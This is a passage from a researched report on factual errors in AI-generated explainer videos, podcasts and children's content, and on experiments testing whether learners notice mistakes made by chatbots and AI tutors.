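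Many statements were nearly right. One narrator said that substrates fit "perfectly" into enzymes, which is true of only a few enzymes. Jones and colleagues worry most about what they call sloppy analogies. In one video, an enzyme coordinates the body's reactions as a conductor leads an orchestra. Both regulate something, but the comparison suggests that a single enzyme is in charge, whereas control of metabolism is spread across many parts of the cell. In another video, worker bees open the gate of a hive to let in the queen, who represents a sodium ion entering a cell. Hives have no such gate, and queens seldom leave. Checking each sentence against a textbook could miss this problem, because an analogy may contain no false statement about biochemistry.

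Most of these errors look like hallucinations, since a student could not easily have found "quaternary proteins" in a textbook. Some of the oversimplifications may come from the many simplified explanations on the web. The pictures also had errors, including a meaningless diagram of a metabolic pathway and misspelled labels such as "eectron". One synthetic narrator read "ETC" (electron transport chain) as "et cetera".

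The judges in this study were specialists in the subject, so their verdicts on individual claims are more reliable than most. But the paper's 5.3% is a share of videos, and it does not give the share of claims that were false. Factual inaccuracy is only one of the 16 types of fault the researchers recorded, which also include poor sound, distracting music and overuse of "delve". The screening was designed to find obvious AI material, so a well-made AI video would have counted as human. Every video that the reviewers judged likely to be AI-generated was classed as slop, so there is no group of careful AI videos for comparison. The searches date from February and March 2025, and today's videos probably have fewer misspelled labels and sound less robotic, which makes them harder to recognise whether or not their biochemistry is more accurate.

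Jones and colleagues also report that the slop was about as popular as other videos, but on YouTube it averaged roughly a tenth as many views per day. That gap was not statistically significant because there were only 47 slop videos and view counts varied widely. The sample was too small to show whether viewers avoid these videos.

### Podcasts and recaps from established companies

AI also makes mistakes when a company with a reputation to protect supplies the source material. In December 2025, The Washington Post launched a feature that turns its articles into personalised podcasts with AI hosts. Within 48 hours, staff had noticed mispronounced names, invented or misattributed quotations, and sources' opinions presented as the newspaper's own position. Tani (2025), in *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*, based this account on internal messages and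 four people familiar with the matter. These podcasts report news rather than teach, but they work like other podcasts generated from documents, and their faults are failures to stay faithful to the source, including any invented quotation that the speaker would have agreed with.

The newspaper had known about the problem. For *‘Iterate through’* (2025), Tani obtained the results of three rounds of internal tests, in which 68% to 84% of scripts failed to meet the newspaper's standards. The review concluded that further small changes to the instructions were unlikely to help much, but the product team still recommended releasing the tool with a label saying it could make errors. NPR's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (2025) found a note in the app advising listeners to "verify information" against the source material. Listeners who follow this advice have to read the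 articles, which undermines the purpose of the podcast. A spokesperson told Tani that the product was still in beta, the testing stage before a full launch.

The high failure rates may reflect a small share of faulty claims, because testers could only pass or fail a whole script and had instructions to fail it when in doubt. Suppose a script makes 40 claims, errors are independent, and one bad claim is enough to fail it. Then 68% of scripts would fail if just under 3% of claims were faulty, and 84% would fail if 4.5% were. Nobody has published the real number of claims per script, and some scripts may have failed for their tone.

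Amazon had a similar failure that month with a video recap of the first season of *Fallout*, a science fiction series on its Prime Video service. Gizmodo reported that the synthetic narrator placed the flashbacks in the 1950s instead of 2077, and that the recap included an emotional climax the AI had made up. The series gives its future America a 1950s look, so the model may have dated the scenes by their appearance. TheWrap's *Amazon Puts Error-Riddled AI ‘Fallout’ Recap Back in the Vault* reports that Amazon took the video down after fans noticed the errors. Those fans had seen the series, but few people who watch a video about medieval cures know the subject well enough to notice its mistakes.

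### Pseudo-history on request

Some videos in China are made to spread falsehoods, such as the clips about moon gods and sheep-people that 经视直播 covered in August 2026. A day earlier, 江苏新闻, the news account of Jiangsu province's broadcaster, had reported in *起猛了，汉族是月球神族，西方人是羊人？* (2026) that most of the clips were AI-generated and that quite a few commenters believed them. The 经视直播 report credits Litchi News, which belongs to the Jiangsu broadcaster, so the two reports amount to one investigation.

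The two reports are good evidence that some viewers believed clips that carried an AI label, but they don't show how many did. Comments are a weak measure of belief because people who agree with a clip may be more likely to comment than those who don't, and some may be joking. The label describes how the clip was made, so a viewer can accept that the pictures are artificial and still believe the story they illustrate.

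These theories also spread before AI video. 浙江宣传's *“伪史论”的五大新动向* (2026), a commentary from the propaganda department of Zhejiang province, traces their spread from authors who lectured and published books to large social media accounts. Platforms banned a group of those accounts in 2025, and many small ones took over with more extreme claims. One theory is that the Tang dynasty never existed. It borrows from a European hypothesis that someone forged the history of the years 614 to 911. A government department has its own interests in what counts as false history, but no serious historian would defend this theory. AI has made such clips much cheaper to produce, but its effect on how many people believe the theories is unknown.

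China National Radio's 中国之声 checked several claims of this kind in *炮制历史谣言、筛选受众卖课，揭露伪史博主的流量生意* (2026), but did not establish whether AI had made the videos. One creator said that the *Bencao Gangmu*, a 16th-century Chinese herbal, contains the earliest record of coffee. The science writer 河森堡 searched the full text for the Chinese word for coffee and did not find it. He adds that even a dictionary from the following dynasty lacks the word's first character. Another creator cited volume 18,234 of the *Yongle Encyclopedia* as proof that Admiral Zheng He's 15th-century treasure ships had steam engines. Most of that encyclopedia is lost, so a precise reference to it is impressive and hard to check.

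A language model could have invented that reference by accident, or a person could have done so on purpose, and the clip would look the same. 河森堡 believes that some of these creators know their claims are false. One had cited Aristotle normally in a book years before saying on camera that Aristotle never existed.

### How common false claims are

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often AI-made explainers are wrong, because a video with a striking error, such as a medieval town with a railway, is more likely to be written about than an accurate one. The BBC's historians discussed clips that had already gone viral, and the Jonestown review covers one unusually lurid subject. The critics mainly list errors and rarely mention how many details they found correct, so their reviews can't be used to calculate an error rate.

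The cases probably exaggerate how bad a typical video is, but they may undercount the errors in the videos that people examined. Fake History Hunter only reviewed eras that the blogger knew something about, and expected specialists in costume or architecture to find many more mistakes.

To fill the gap, writers sometimes cite surveys of how much AI material platforms show. The best known is Kapwing's, which found that 21% of the first 500 Shorts shown to one new YouTube account were AI-generated. Later reports describe this figure less precisely. Kapwing's own later report calls the 104 AI-generated videos "AI brainrot", although the original survey counted brainrot separately and found 165 such videos. Landymore's *“Educational” YouTube AI Slop Encourages Kids to Play in Traffic*, an article mainly about children's videos, cites the figure as a share of YouTube's whole feed, but a test of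 one account's Shorts cannot establish that.

Kapwing repeated the exercise on TikTok with data from May 2026 and found that 294 of the first 500 videos, or 59%, were AI slop. Its breakdown by category is more relevant to explainers. Staff classified 10,742 videos from popular tags in 20 categories and counted 35.0% of those in Science and Education as slop, 33.8% in Health and 33.5% in History, compared with 1.3% in Fashion. Kapwing gains publicity from high percentages, and The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* points out that the classification was subjective and that the company, which sells video-editing tools, has a commercial interest in content made by people.

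Researchers without such an interest found less, but still a lot. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found synthetic images in about a quarter of TikTok search results in Spain in mid-2025, and similar shares in Germany and Poland. Instagram had considerably less. By contrast, Jones and colleagues classed only 3.7% of their TikTok videos as slop. Kapwing's figure of 35.0% may be higher partly because slop grew in the 15 months between the two counts. But Jones and colleagues searched for specialised topics such as the urea cycle, while Kapwing looked at the featured videos under popular tags, where creators seeking views are more likely to post.

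None of these percentages measures accuracy. Kapwing counted a video as slop if it obviously used AI visuals, or if it was a low-quality compilation with a clearly AI-generated script and voice. That definition would include an accurate film about the moon with AI pictures, but probably not a false script that a language model wrote and a person read on camera.

The share of false claims in a feed also depends on the error rate within the videos. If 21% of the videos are AI-made and every video makes the same number of claims, false claims from AI-made videos would make up about 0.4% of all claims in the feed at a 2% error rate, and about 4% at a 20% error rate. Kapwing's figure is equally compatible with both rates. Mistakes in human-made videos would add to these totals.

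No one appears to have measured that second number in published videos, perhaps because it would take so much work. Researchers would have to sample the explainers people watch, list every checkable claim, and ask specialists to judge the claims without knowing how each video was made. If each of the roughly 1,350 claims in a three-hour sleep video took five minutes to check, one video would take a historian about 112 hours, or nearly three working weeks.

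## What do AI-made "educational" videos teach young children?

Adults can catch some errors in a garbled explainer because they already know part of what it teaches. An adult who sees "Conmecticut" on a map of the United States knows it is a mistake, but a five-year-old may never have seen the name. Reporters at three news organisations have found false or unsafe material in AI-made videos that reach children. It is much less clear what children learn from this material.

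### How the videos reach children

In 2023, BBC journalists found more than 50 YouTube channels, in more than 20 languages, that presented false science as science teaching. According to BBC Newsround's *AI used to target kids with disinformation*, the videos claimed, for example, that ancient pyramids produced electricity and that humans do not cause climate change. AI-detection tools and expert analysis indicated that most of the videos used AI-generated text and images and reused material from genuine science videos. One producer replied that its content was meant as entertainment and did not target children, and that it did not use AI for most of its scripts.

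The journalists then set up children's accounts on the main YouTube site and watched genuine science videos for four days. YouTube began recommending the false ones as well, and clicking on those brought up more channels like them. A child could therefore come across false videos just by watching genuine science videos, although the BBC did not report what share of the recommendations were false.

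The New York Times ran a similar test in early 2026, but for much younger viewers. In *How generated AI videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed*, Lajka describes how reporters opened a private browser, played a video from a popular children's channel such as CoComelon or Ms Rachel, and then scrolled through the Shorts YouTube recommended for 15 minutes at a time. Over several weeks they reviewed more than 1,000 videos, many from channels that claimed to teach toddlers about animals and the alphabet.

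In one session, more than 40% of the videos after CoComelon's "Wheels on the Bus" appeared to contain AI visuals. The reporters checked each one by eye. Some carried YouTube's label for "altered or synthetic content", and others had visual errors or distorted backgrounds. Because some AI videos looked too smooth to identify by eye, the reporters also used an AI detector, which sometimes flagged the music and voices.

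The 40% comes from a single 15-minute session, and the article gives no average, so the share may have been unusually high. People already quote the figure more broadly. At the Brookings Institution's panel discussion *Behind the Screen* (2026), Rachel Franz of the campaign group Fairplay gave it as the share of AI content in what YouTube recommends after popular preschool shows. The figure also measures AI visuals, not mistakes. The session used a private browser, which starts with no viewing history, whereas a toddler's recommendations usually depend on what the family has watched.

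For *YouTube Viewing and Content Quality in Toddlers*, Woods, McClure and colleagues (2026) collected links to the 1,032 YouTube videos that 158 American two-year-olds had watched most recently, between 2022 and 2024. Half of the videos ran for more than 12 minutes. The AI clips that the Times described lasted about 30 seconds at most, so clips of this kind probably took up a small part of most toddlers' viewing at that time. They may well take up more now.

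### False facts, unsafe behaviour and nonsense

Sullivan (2026) begins *AI ‘Slop’ Is Flooding Children’s Media. Parents Should Be Very Alarmed*, published by the American education news site The 74, with "Vroom Vroom! Car Ride Song", a cartoon labelled as an educational nursery rhyme. Viewers had played it almost 50,000 times in five months. Two children sing "Red means stop, and green means right" while they ride in the front of a moving car without seat belts. The girl then floats alongside the car, and the children's hair and clothes keep changing. Later, the children walk down the middle of a road with cars behind them.

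The song's channel had posted more than 10,000 videos in seven months, or about 50 a day. Sesame Street has posted about 3,900 in its 20 years on YouTube.

This short video contains a false fact, an unsafe example and a lot of nonsense. These do different kinds of harm, though critics tend to call them all misinformation.

A false fact does harm if the child learns it, which depends partly on the child's age. In a song about the 50 states, the voice sings "Louisiana" correctly while the subtitle reads "Louggisslia". Other subtitles include "Oklolodia" and "Ribio Island". *Attention to text in video predicts young children's orthographic knowledge* cites eye-tracking research in which children who recognised more letters and words looked more at the print in storybooks. So a two-year-old will probably ignore the subtitles, but a six-year-old learning to spell might copy them.

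Sullivan also describes a video about vowels that shows consonants and pairs letters with the wrong sounds. This is probably worse than the misspelled states, since the lesson is meant to teach which letters match which sounds. Carla Engelbrecht, who has made digital products for Sesame Street and PBS Kids, told Sullivan that mixed signals like these delay learning. She has a stake in the problem because she is developing a tool to detect AI slop, but her reasoning is plausible, since a child who hears "green means go" from a parent and "green means right" from a song has to work out which to believe.

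A child who copies an unsafe example can be harmed without believing anything false. Engelbrecht found videos of a baby swallowing whole grapes, which can choke an infant, and eating honey, which can cause infant botulism. In another, a teacher eats raw elderberries, which are toxic. A toddler can pick up a grape, but a baby young enough to get botulism from honey doesn't choose its own food, so the honey example is more likely to mislead a parent or older sibling who is also watching.

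It is not known how often children copy what they see in these videos. *Influence of Mothers/Grandmothers Coviewing Cartoons With Children on Children’s Viewing Experience* warns that cartoons can lead to life-threatening imitation, citing news reports, including one about an eight-year-old girl in Chengdu who climbed in imitation of characters from *Boonie Bears*. These reports show that imitation can be dangerous, but they provide little evidence of how common it is.

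Nonsense is the most conspicuous part of these videos. In one version of "Old MacDonald Had a Farm", a horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg. In a popular type of clip, AI-generated animals dive into swimming pools. Rachel Barr, a developmental psychologist at Georgetown University, told the Times that the animal and the pool could each be real but don't belong together. The child has to work to fit them together and learns nothing about swimming or the animal.

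Nonsense is also an old and harmless part of children's entertainment, as in the nursery rhyme where the cow jumps over the moon. Bloomberg's *YouTube Creators Find a New Consumer for AI Slop* (2025) describes a creator who asked ChatGPT for lyrics with "playful nonsense words" like "la la", which a human songwriter might have written too. The main problem with an incoherent video is that it takes up time the child could have spent on something better. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who studies children's media, said at the Brookings panel that creators often add a few letters and colours so that they can call a video educational. Such a video might contain no errors and still teach very little.

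### What children believe after watching

Of the three, only the BBC showed the videos to children and asked what they thought. Two groups of 10- to 12-year-olds, one in Britain and one in Thailand, watched a video about UFO and alien conspiracies and another that said the Pyramids of Giza generated electricity. One girl said she had been unsure whether aliens exist but now thought they do. Another child said they hadn't known people could make electricity so long ago. When the journalists explained that the videos were made with AI and contained false information, the children were shocked, and one boy said he was "really confused".

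These reactions show that some children of this age will accept a false video, at least for a few minutes. The pyramid comment is the clearer example, since nobody knows whether aliens exist. But the BBC did not say how many children took part or how many doubted what they saw. Adults also chose the videos, which may have made the claims seem more trustworthy than they would in an ordinary feed.

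One child noticed that the voice wasn't human and found this funny. The BBC doesn't say whether that child also doubted the claims, and it is easy to confuse recognising an AI voice with doubting what it says. Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026) tested only whether children can tell AI-made content from human-made content, in *Children’s susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*. They told 37 children aged 6 to 10 about a "SmartBot" and a human called Ms Shelby, then asked which of them had produced each of 128 short texts and pictures, half of which came from each source. The children were right 49% of the time, about the same as guessing, while a group of adults were right 59% of the time.

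Children who used more technology at home did worse on this test, but the devices didn't necessarily cause their mistakes, and the sample was small and mostly well-off. The materials included no video, and the children did not have to judge whether anything was true. Even so, Langer and colleagues found no earlier published study of whether children can tell AI-made material from human work.

No one appears to have measured what children come to believe from AI-made educational videos, though an experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could ask four-year-olds what a green light means, show half of them the "Vroom Vroom" song and the other half a corrected version, and ask again a week later. They could test road safety with toy cars and figures. Because teaching small children false things raises ethical problems, the researchers would need to choose harmless errors and correct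 them afterwards.

### Telling fantasy from reality

Until someone runs that experiment, the best evidence comes from older research on television and picture books. The specialists quoted by the Times worry that young children can't distinguish fantasy from reality, but in the older experiments children often made the opposite mistake of thinking that real things were made up.

*Children's Reality Status Judgments of Digital Media* reviews studies of whether children think what they see on screen is real. Children of three or four are more likely than older ones to treat television pictures as real objects. Some studies suggest that five-year-olds think nobody on television is real, while seven-year-olds are better at telling the news from a cartoon. In one study, four-year-olds knew that fantastical events were not real, but they often said that real events couldn't happen either. *The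 Role of Book Features in Young Children's Transfer of Information* cites researchers who call young children "naïve skeptics" because they tend to reject true information in stories more than they accept false information.

Preschoolers may therefore be less likely than adults fear to believe that horses have arms. But a video that mixes facts with magic could lead them to reject the facts. For example, a child who sees a whale breathe air and then turn into an ice cream might decide that both are pretend.

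But this research mostly concerns programmes with fairly clear signs of fantasy, while many AI clips look like real film. McCall Booth, a psychologist at Georgetown, told the Times that children who get used to improbable scenes that look real may find it harder to identify fakes later.

The closest experiments appear in *Is It Oscar-Worthy?*, which found that realistic acting confuses preschoolers. Its explanation is that such acting is so similar to ordinary behaviour that children may not see it as a performance. A lifelike AI giraffe on a diving board could have the same effect, but nobody has tested this.

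### Trusting a confident voice

In Scientific American's *Kids See a Lot More Misinformation Than We Think*, the cognitive scientist Evan Orticio writes that by about age three or four, children prefer to believe people who are accurate, confident and informed. A synthetic narrator always sounds confident, and children can judge its accuracy only on subjects they already know.

Orticio and his colleagues also found that four-year-olds who had noticed false information on a digital platform looked for more evidence before accepting a new claim from it. Children who had seen nothing wrong hardly checked at all.

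If this carries over to video, an obvious mistake may do less harm than a subtle one. A four-year-old who hears a narrator call a dog a cat has a reason to be careful about what the narrator says next, but gets no such warning from a narrator who names every animal correctly and then misnames a state. It is unclear whether the child would become wary of that one video, its channel or everything on the screen.

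### Learning from very short clips

Barr told the Times that short videos move too fast for children under five and leave too little time for a story, but noted that few studies have looked at short-form video and young children. *Taming the endless scroll?* adds that reviews of this research often mix up the effects of the content, the platform and how the platform delivers videos.

Research on ordinary television supports part of Barr's argument. *When Seeing Is Better than Doing* describes an experiment with *Blue's Clues*, an American preschool programme that teaches problem-solving. After one viewing, children aged three to five could use a strategy from the show on a similar problem. They had to watch the same episode five times before they could apply it to problems that looked different. Babies find this even harder, and Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) reports that infants under 18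 months have difficulty transferring what they see on a screen to the real world.

This weakens the case for calling the clips educational, but it also makes their errors less worrying. A child who learns little about the letter G from a 30-second video probably won't pick up many false beliefs from it either. Songs may be an exception, because small children like to hear the same one again and again, so they would hear a wrong line in a favourite song many times.

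### Old effects and new errors

Syeda Jaria Hassan makes AI videos for children full-time in Sargodha, Pakistan. She defended her work to the Times, saying that children's television and other YouTube channels also rely heavily on visual effects and that she is following a model that has existed for years.

The videos that Woods and colleagues collected support her view that children's YouTube was already poor before AI made it cheaper to produce. At least three-quarters of them had been online since about spring 2023 or earlier, before AI video tools were widely useful, so people must have made most of them by older methods. Of the videos collected, 39% had distracting effects such as superfluous animations and giggles, and about 22% showed some bad behaviour, ranging from vanity to violence. Only 17% of those the researchers could assess had strong educational content.

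However, her argument doesn't excuse factual errors such as a misspelled state, which are a different problem from sparkles. Woods and colleagues did not check the videos for accuracy, so there is no comparable error rate for the older videos.

Hassan, a former Montessori teacher, also showed some of her videos to her old pupils. She says in *How A.I.-Generated Videos Are Distorting Your Child’s YouTube Feed*, a fuller version of the Times article, that they quickly learned the sounds, spellings and letters. She did not describe a test, and she earns her living from the videos. But children may well learn letters from a video that shows the letters correctly, even if AI made the pictures.

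The same article gives a better-supported example. Ying Xu, an education researcher at Harvard, worked with the producers of the PBS Kids show *Elinor Wonders Why* on an interactive version. People designed the lesson, and AI let Elinor ask questions and respond to each child's answers. Xu found that these conversations helped children understand science concepts.

David Lowenstein, a former PBS Kids executive, described the usual process at the Brookings panel. The team sets learning goals before anyone writes a script, then tests unfinished episodes on children and changes whatever confuses them. Setting learning goals alone would probably have caught "green means right". A channel that posts 50 videos a day has about half an hour to make each one, even if it works around the clock.

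### What paediatricians advise

Paediatric organisations have advised against AI-made video for young children without waiting for direct evidence. A guide from the American Academy of Pediatrics tells parents of young children to avoid AI-generated or highly sensationalised content and to be cautious about short videos. The Canadian Paediatric Society's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) goes further and says that children under five should not see AI-made video at all, because it has no benefit and can only confuse children and overwhelm their ability to learn.

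That is too sweeping, given Xu's results. *AI Slop or High-Quality Screen Content?*, from the American early-childhood organisation Zero to Three, more carefully says that AI-made content is not always slop and that the problem is a lack of care and checking. Still, families lose little by following the Canadian rule, because they can replace an AI-made alphabet song with a good one made by people.

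AI-made videos can be hard to avoid. The Times reporters needed a detector to identify some of them, and YouTube does not require labels on AI-made cartoons. Switching to YouTube Kids helps only partly. Sullivan found none of her examples there, but the Times did find AI videos on the app. Previewing the first few seconds isn't enough, since some errors come midway through.

Parents can more easily choose a programme they already trust than screen out everything made with AI. Radesky says some parents use YouTube only to find shows they loved as children, such as *Little Bear*. For families who let children browse, she suggests hiding Shorts where possible and keeping the screen in the living room, without headphones, so that a parent can hear what is playing. A parent who is only listening might catch a spoken error such as "green means right", but would miss a visual one such as the children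 walking in the road.

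## Can viewers and learners notice the errors?

A parent who hears "green means right" can catch the mistake because they already know what a green light means. Few viewers of a long video about medieval wages know what a thatcher earned, so most would have to notice a false figure in some other way, perhaps by seeing that it contradicts an earlier sentence or by looking it up.

Most research on whether people notice errors concerns chatbots, not videos, and two experiments from the same 2025 conference seem to disagree. In one, learners missed most of the errors and did much worse because of them. In the other, people learned from feedback that was always wrong.

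### A chatbot that taught wrong statistics

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues programmed a chatbot to make specific factual errors while helping people learn introductory statistics. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from Tiffany Li's university, describes the set-up. The 177 college students and adult learners worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help, consult an online textbook or use search engines. Each chatbot answer had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage reports.

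On average, participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error made by the chatbot. Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% on the same problems for participants whose chatbot made no errors.

The 15% could understate how many errors people noticed, since someone may spot a mistake without pressing the button. But people who noticed an error could have found the right answer in the textbook, so the low scores suggest that most people did not notice. The study was quasi-experimental, without full random assignment, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap of at least 30 points, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

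The surveys and interviews suggest why people missed so many errors. Many checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This saves experts time, but beginners know too little to notice many conflicts. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better, especially if the topic was new to them, and Li says that its eloquent, confident style made it seem competent. Participants who trusted it less correctly reported its errors more often.

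Non-native English speakers and people with little chatbot experience were less likely to report the errors. Women and people who knew less about statistics had larger drops in their practice scores. The two measures are separate, since someone can fail to report a wrong answer and still solve the problem from the textbook. The result for non-native speakers may also matter for explainer videos, because English narration on YouTube reaches people all over the world.

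### Feedback that was always wrong

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, all of which worked on 12 mathematics problems. Three groups received feedback from a language model, with errors in none, half or all of the cases, depending on the group. The fourth received no feedback.

Both the group with accurate feedback and the group whose feedback always contained errors learned significantly more than the group with no feedback. The researchers report no such advantage for the group whose feedback sometimes contained errors.

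They suggest that learners in the 100% group noticed the errors, spent more time on the feedback and thought harder about it. Some evidence supports this. That group took longer and felt more confused than the group without feedback, and learners rated the feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors. But the experiment did not test the explanation directly. Another possibility is that feedback with one wrong step can still show a useful method.

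Neither idea easily explains why the 50% group did not benefit as much. Perhaps people who always get bad feedback learn to work things out for themselves, while people who get a mixture keep trying to use the feedback. Chance may also have contributed, since each group had only about 63 learners.

Each lesson used the same two questions before and after the feedback, which limits what the gains can show. Repetition alone can't explain the difference between the groups, since the learners without feedback also saw the questions twice. But a learner who had worked out the answer to one question could repeat it later without being able to solve a new problem of the same kind.

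The abstract also contradicts itself about how useful learners found the feedback. According to one sentence, the 100% group rated it as more useful than the other two feedback groups did, but according to a later one, perceived usefulness fell as errors increased. The later sentence is probably correct, because the researchers go on to argue that learners' impressions are a poor guide to what they learn, and that argument depends on usefulness falling while learning holds up. The full paper's data should settle the point, but until someone checks them, the abstract is not evidence that people prefer wrong feedback.

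### Why the results differ

One difference is how often the errors occurred. A tutor that is wrong every time soon gives learners a reason to distrust it, but real AI tutors make far fewer mistakes. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, a 2025 trial in British classrooms, human tutors reviewed 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM, a Google model for teaching, and flagged factual errors in five. One message gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3. Another had a stray word in Chinese or Japanese characters in an English sentence. With about one error in 720 messages, a pupil would have little reason to be suspicious.

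AI-made explainers are probably less accurate than LearnLM, but a typical one is still much closer to it than to a tutor that is always wrong. A viewer who hears 49 true claims for every false one has good reason to believe the narrator, and so believes the false claim too.

The tasks also differed in how easy it was to notice a mistake. Someone who has just solved an equation can compare their answer with the feedback and redo the calculation if the two disagree. A learner may not notice a wrong explanation of a statistical concept, because applying it can still produce a plausible answer. Even in mathematics, some errors are harder to notice than others. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that a 2023 study by Li and co-authors found students have more trouble detecting feedback that calls their wrong answer right, probably because few people recheck an answer after hearing that it is correct.

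Programming is the clearest example of a task that exposes errors. A student surveyed for *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026) described AI-written code for an Arduino, a small programmable circuit board, that looked correct but failed when the student ran it. Viewers can't test a historical claim, such as one about Anne Boleyn, by running it.

Prior knowledge mattered in both experiments, but in different ways. Steinbach and colleagues found that learners with higher pre-test scores were better at recognising inaccurate feedback, but prior knowledge did not significantly change how errors affected learning. In the statistics study, errors harmed learning more among people who knew less. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), citing a 2024 study by Prather and co-authors, describes a similar split among beginner programmers. Stronger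 beginners could ignore an AI's poor suggestions, but those suggestions misled struggling beginners further.

The two experiments are compatible. People can learn despite constant errors when a task lets them check the answer, but they can miss most errors when they have to rely on the teacher. The statistics study applies better to explainer videos, because their viewers are usually new to the details and have nothing to calculate.

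### When people know they are looking for errors

Some newer studies report much better detection. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students solutions to four physics questions, generated by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Two of the solutions were wrong, and the students rejected them 94.7% and 89.5% of the time. They also rejected correct solutions 21.1% of the time. One sentence in the paper states that students were worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones, but the paper's figures show the opposite.

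These students were well placed to notice errors. They had taken or were taking the relevant courses, and they could try to solve each multiple-choice question themselves. The survey had also just asked how confident they were at detecting hallucinations, so they knew what to look for. Students who used AI more frequently tended to do worse (correlation -0.36), but four questions and 38 students are too few to show much about why.

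Being suspicious of everything is a poor way to find rare errors in a long video, even for a viewer who could match these students' results. In the earlier example of a three-hour script with 27 false claims among 1,350, such a viewer would catch about 25 of the false ones but also reject about 280 true ones, so only one in 12 rejected claims would be false. At the 15% rate from the statistics study, the viewer would catch four of the 27. These figures are not forecasts, since nobody judges 1,350 claims in a row.

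Deutsch and Oca also mention a study in which people missed errors in nearly 40% of cases. That study, published by Kabir and co-authors in 2024, examined ChatGPT's answers to programming questions from Stack Overflow. More than half of the answers were wrong. Because the participants were checking an older model's programming answers, the 40% figure doesn't measure the share of errors that video viewers miss.

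Learners can also be cautious about an AI's answer without having detected an error. In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* (Suárez and González, 2026), 20 trainee physics teachers in Montevideo attempted a problem about the electric field of a charged rod. Each then asked an AI to solve it and read the solution once. All 20 solutions were correct, but none of the trainees accepted theirs straight away. Sixteen thought the solution was probably valid but wanted to check something, and four withheld acceptance.

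Twelve of the trainees had been unable to solve the problem themselves, mostly because of the integrals. They doubted their own understanding because they could not follow the mathematics, and so could not tell whether it was right. A history video seldom causes this kind of doubt. Anyone can follow the sentence "a thatcher earned fourpence a day", so beginners lack one of the few reasons they might have to doubt it.

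Experts miss errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the wrong ratings and objected to 10% of the good ones. They caught 55% of ratings that were off by four points, but only 29% of those off by two. The study tested ratings rather than factual claims, but a historian watching a video would probably also notice a large error, such as a railway in a plague town, more easily than a smaller one, such as a wage that is a third too high.

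Some false answers seem more plausible than the truth. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested people on questions that most participants in a pilot had got wrong. When the AI gave no explanation or sources, people agreed with 78.2% of its wrong answers but only 67.2% of its right ones. They were also more confident about the wrong ones and spent less time on them. The researchers attribute this to their choice of hard questions and don't expect it to apply generally. But it probably does apply to web myths, because a narrator who says Vikings wore horned helmets confirms what many viewers already believe.

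### What a viewer can't do

People who suspect a chatbot's answer is wrong can question the chatbot about it. When Shoufan and Esmaeil asked 63 computer engineering students how they identify hallucinations, 46% of the useful comments described some form of checking. Most of these involved another source, such as lecture slides or a textbook, but 30% involved going back to the same model, for example to ask the question again and see whether the answer changed. The other comments described judging the answer itself, often by whether it seemed illogical or unexpected. The survey can't measure how well these methods work, because students can only report the hallucinations they noticed.

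Replaying a video only repeats the claim, so a viewer who wants to check it has to pause, remember exactly what was said and find a source elsewhere, since few narrators give one. This is possible in a one-minute clip, but in a three-hour video the narrator moves on to another claim within seconds, and someone cooking or lying in bed is unlikely to stop for each one.

Pupils who are warned that an AI tutor can make mistakes also need a way to act on the warning. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) tested 252 pupils in Tokyo, some of whom read that their maths tutor, a cartoon fox, could make mistakes. These pupils asked the fox for an average of 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 among the others, but their error rates did not differ significantly. Because the fox never made a mistake, the study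 can't show whether the warning would have helped pupils catch one.

Length may also affect whether people notice errors. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* that people noticed more logical errors when the chatbot gave shorter answers, although they did not consult other sources more often. Sleep videos, by contrast, have hours of narration and no obvious place to stop and think.

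Most of these experiments also used errors that researchers had planted or selected. *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024), which tested errors written into AI answers by hand, warns that mistakes in real conversations are likely to be much harder to identify. If so, laboratory detection rates are more likely to be too high than too low.

### A video that taught false physics

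The closest experiment used actual explainer videos, made by people rather than AI. For *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022) produced two videos about force. Both ran for a little over two minutes and used the same male voice, stick figures and example of a golf ball that rolls to a stop.

The correct video explained that a force changes an object's motion, so the ball stops because friction slows it. The other video taught that a moving object stores force and that the ball stops when its force runs out. This false explanation fits everyday experience, since a bicycle also slows down when the rider stops pedalling.

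The researchers randomly assigned 149 trainee primary-school teachers, most of whom knew little physics, to watch one of the videos. Everyone took a test before and after watching, with some answers that fitted the correct theory and others that fitted the false one. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Video | False theory, before | False theory, after | Correct theory, before | Correct theory, after |
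|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Correct | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

Both groups learned what their video taught and were about equally satisfied with it. On a scale where 1 is the strongest belief that the video was correct and clear and that the viewer now understood force, the false video scored 1.66 and the correct one 1.71, a difference that was not statistically significant. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected the false video to seem more convincing, and it did not, but nothing in the ratings suggests that its viewers noticed a problem. The scale combines ten questions, so it doesn't show how many viewers had doubts.

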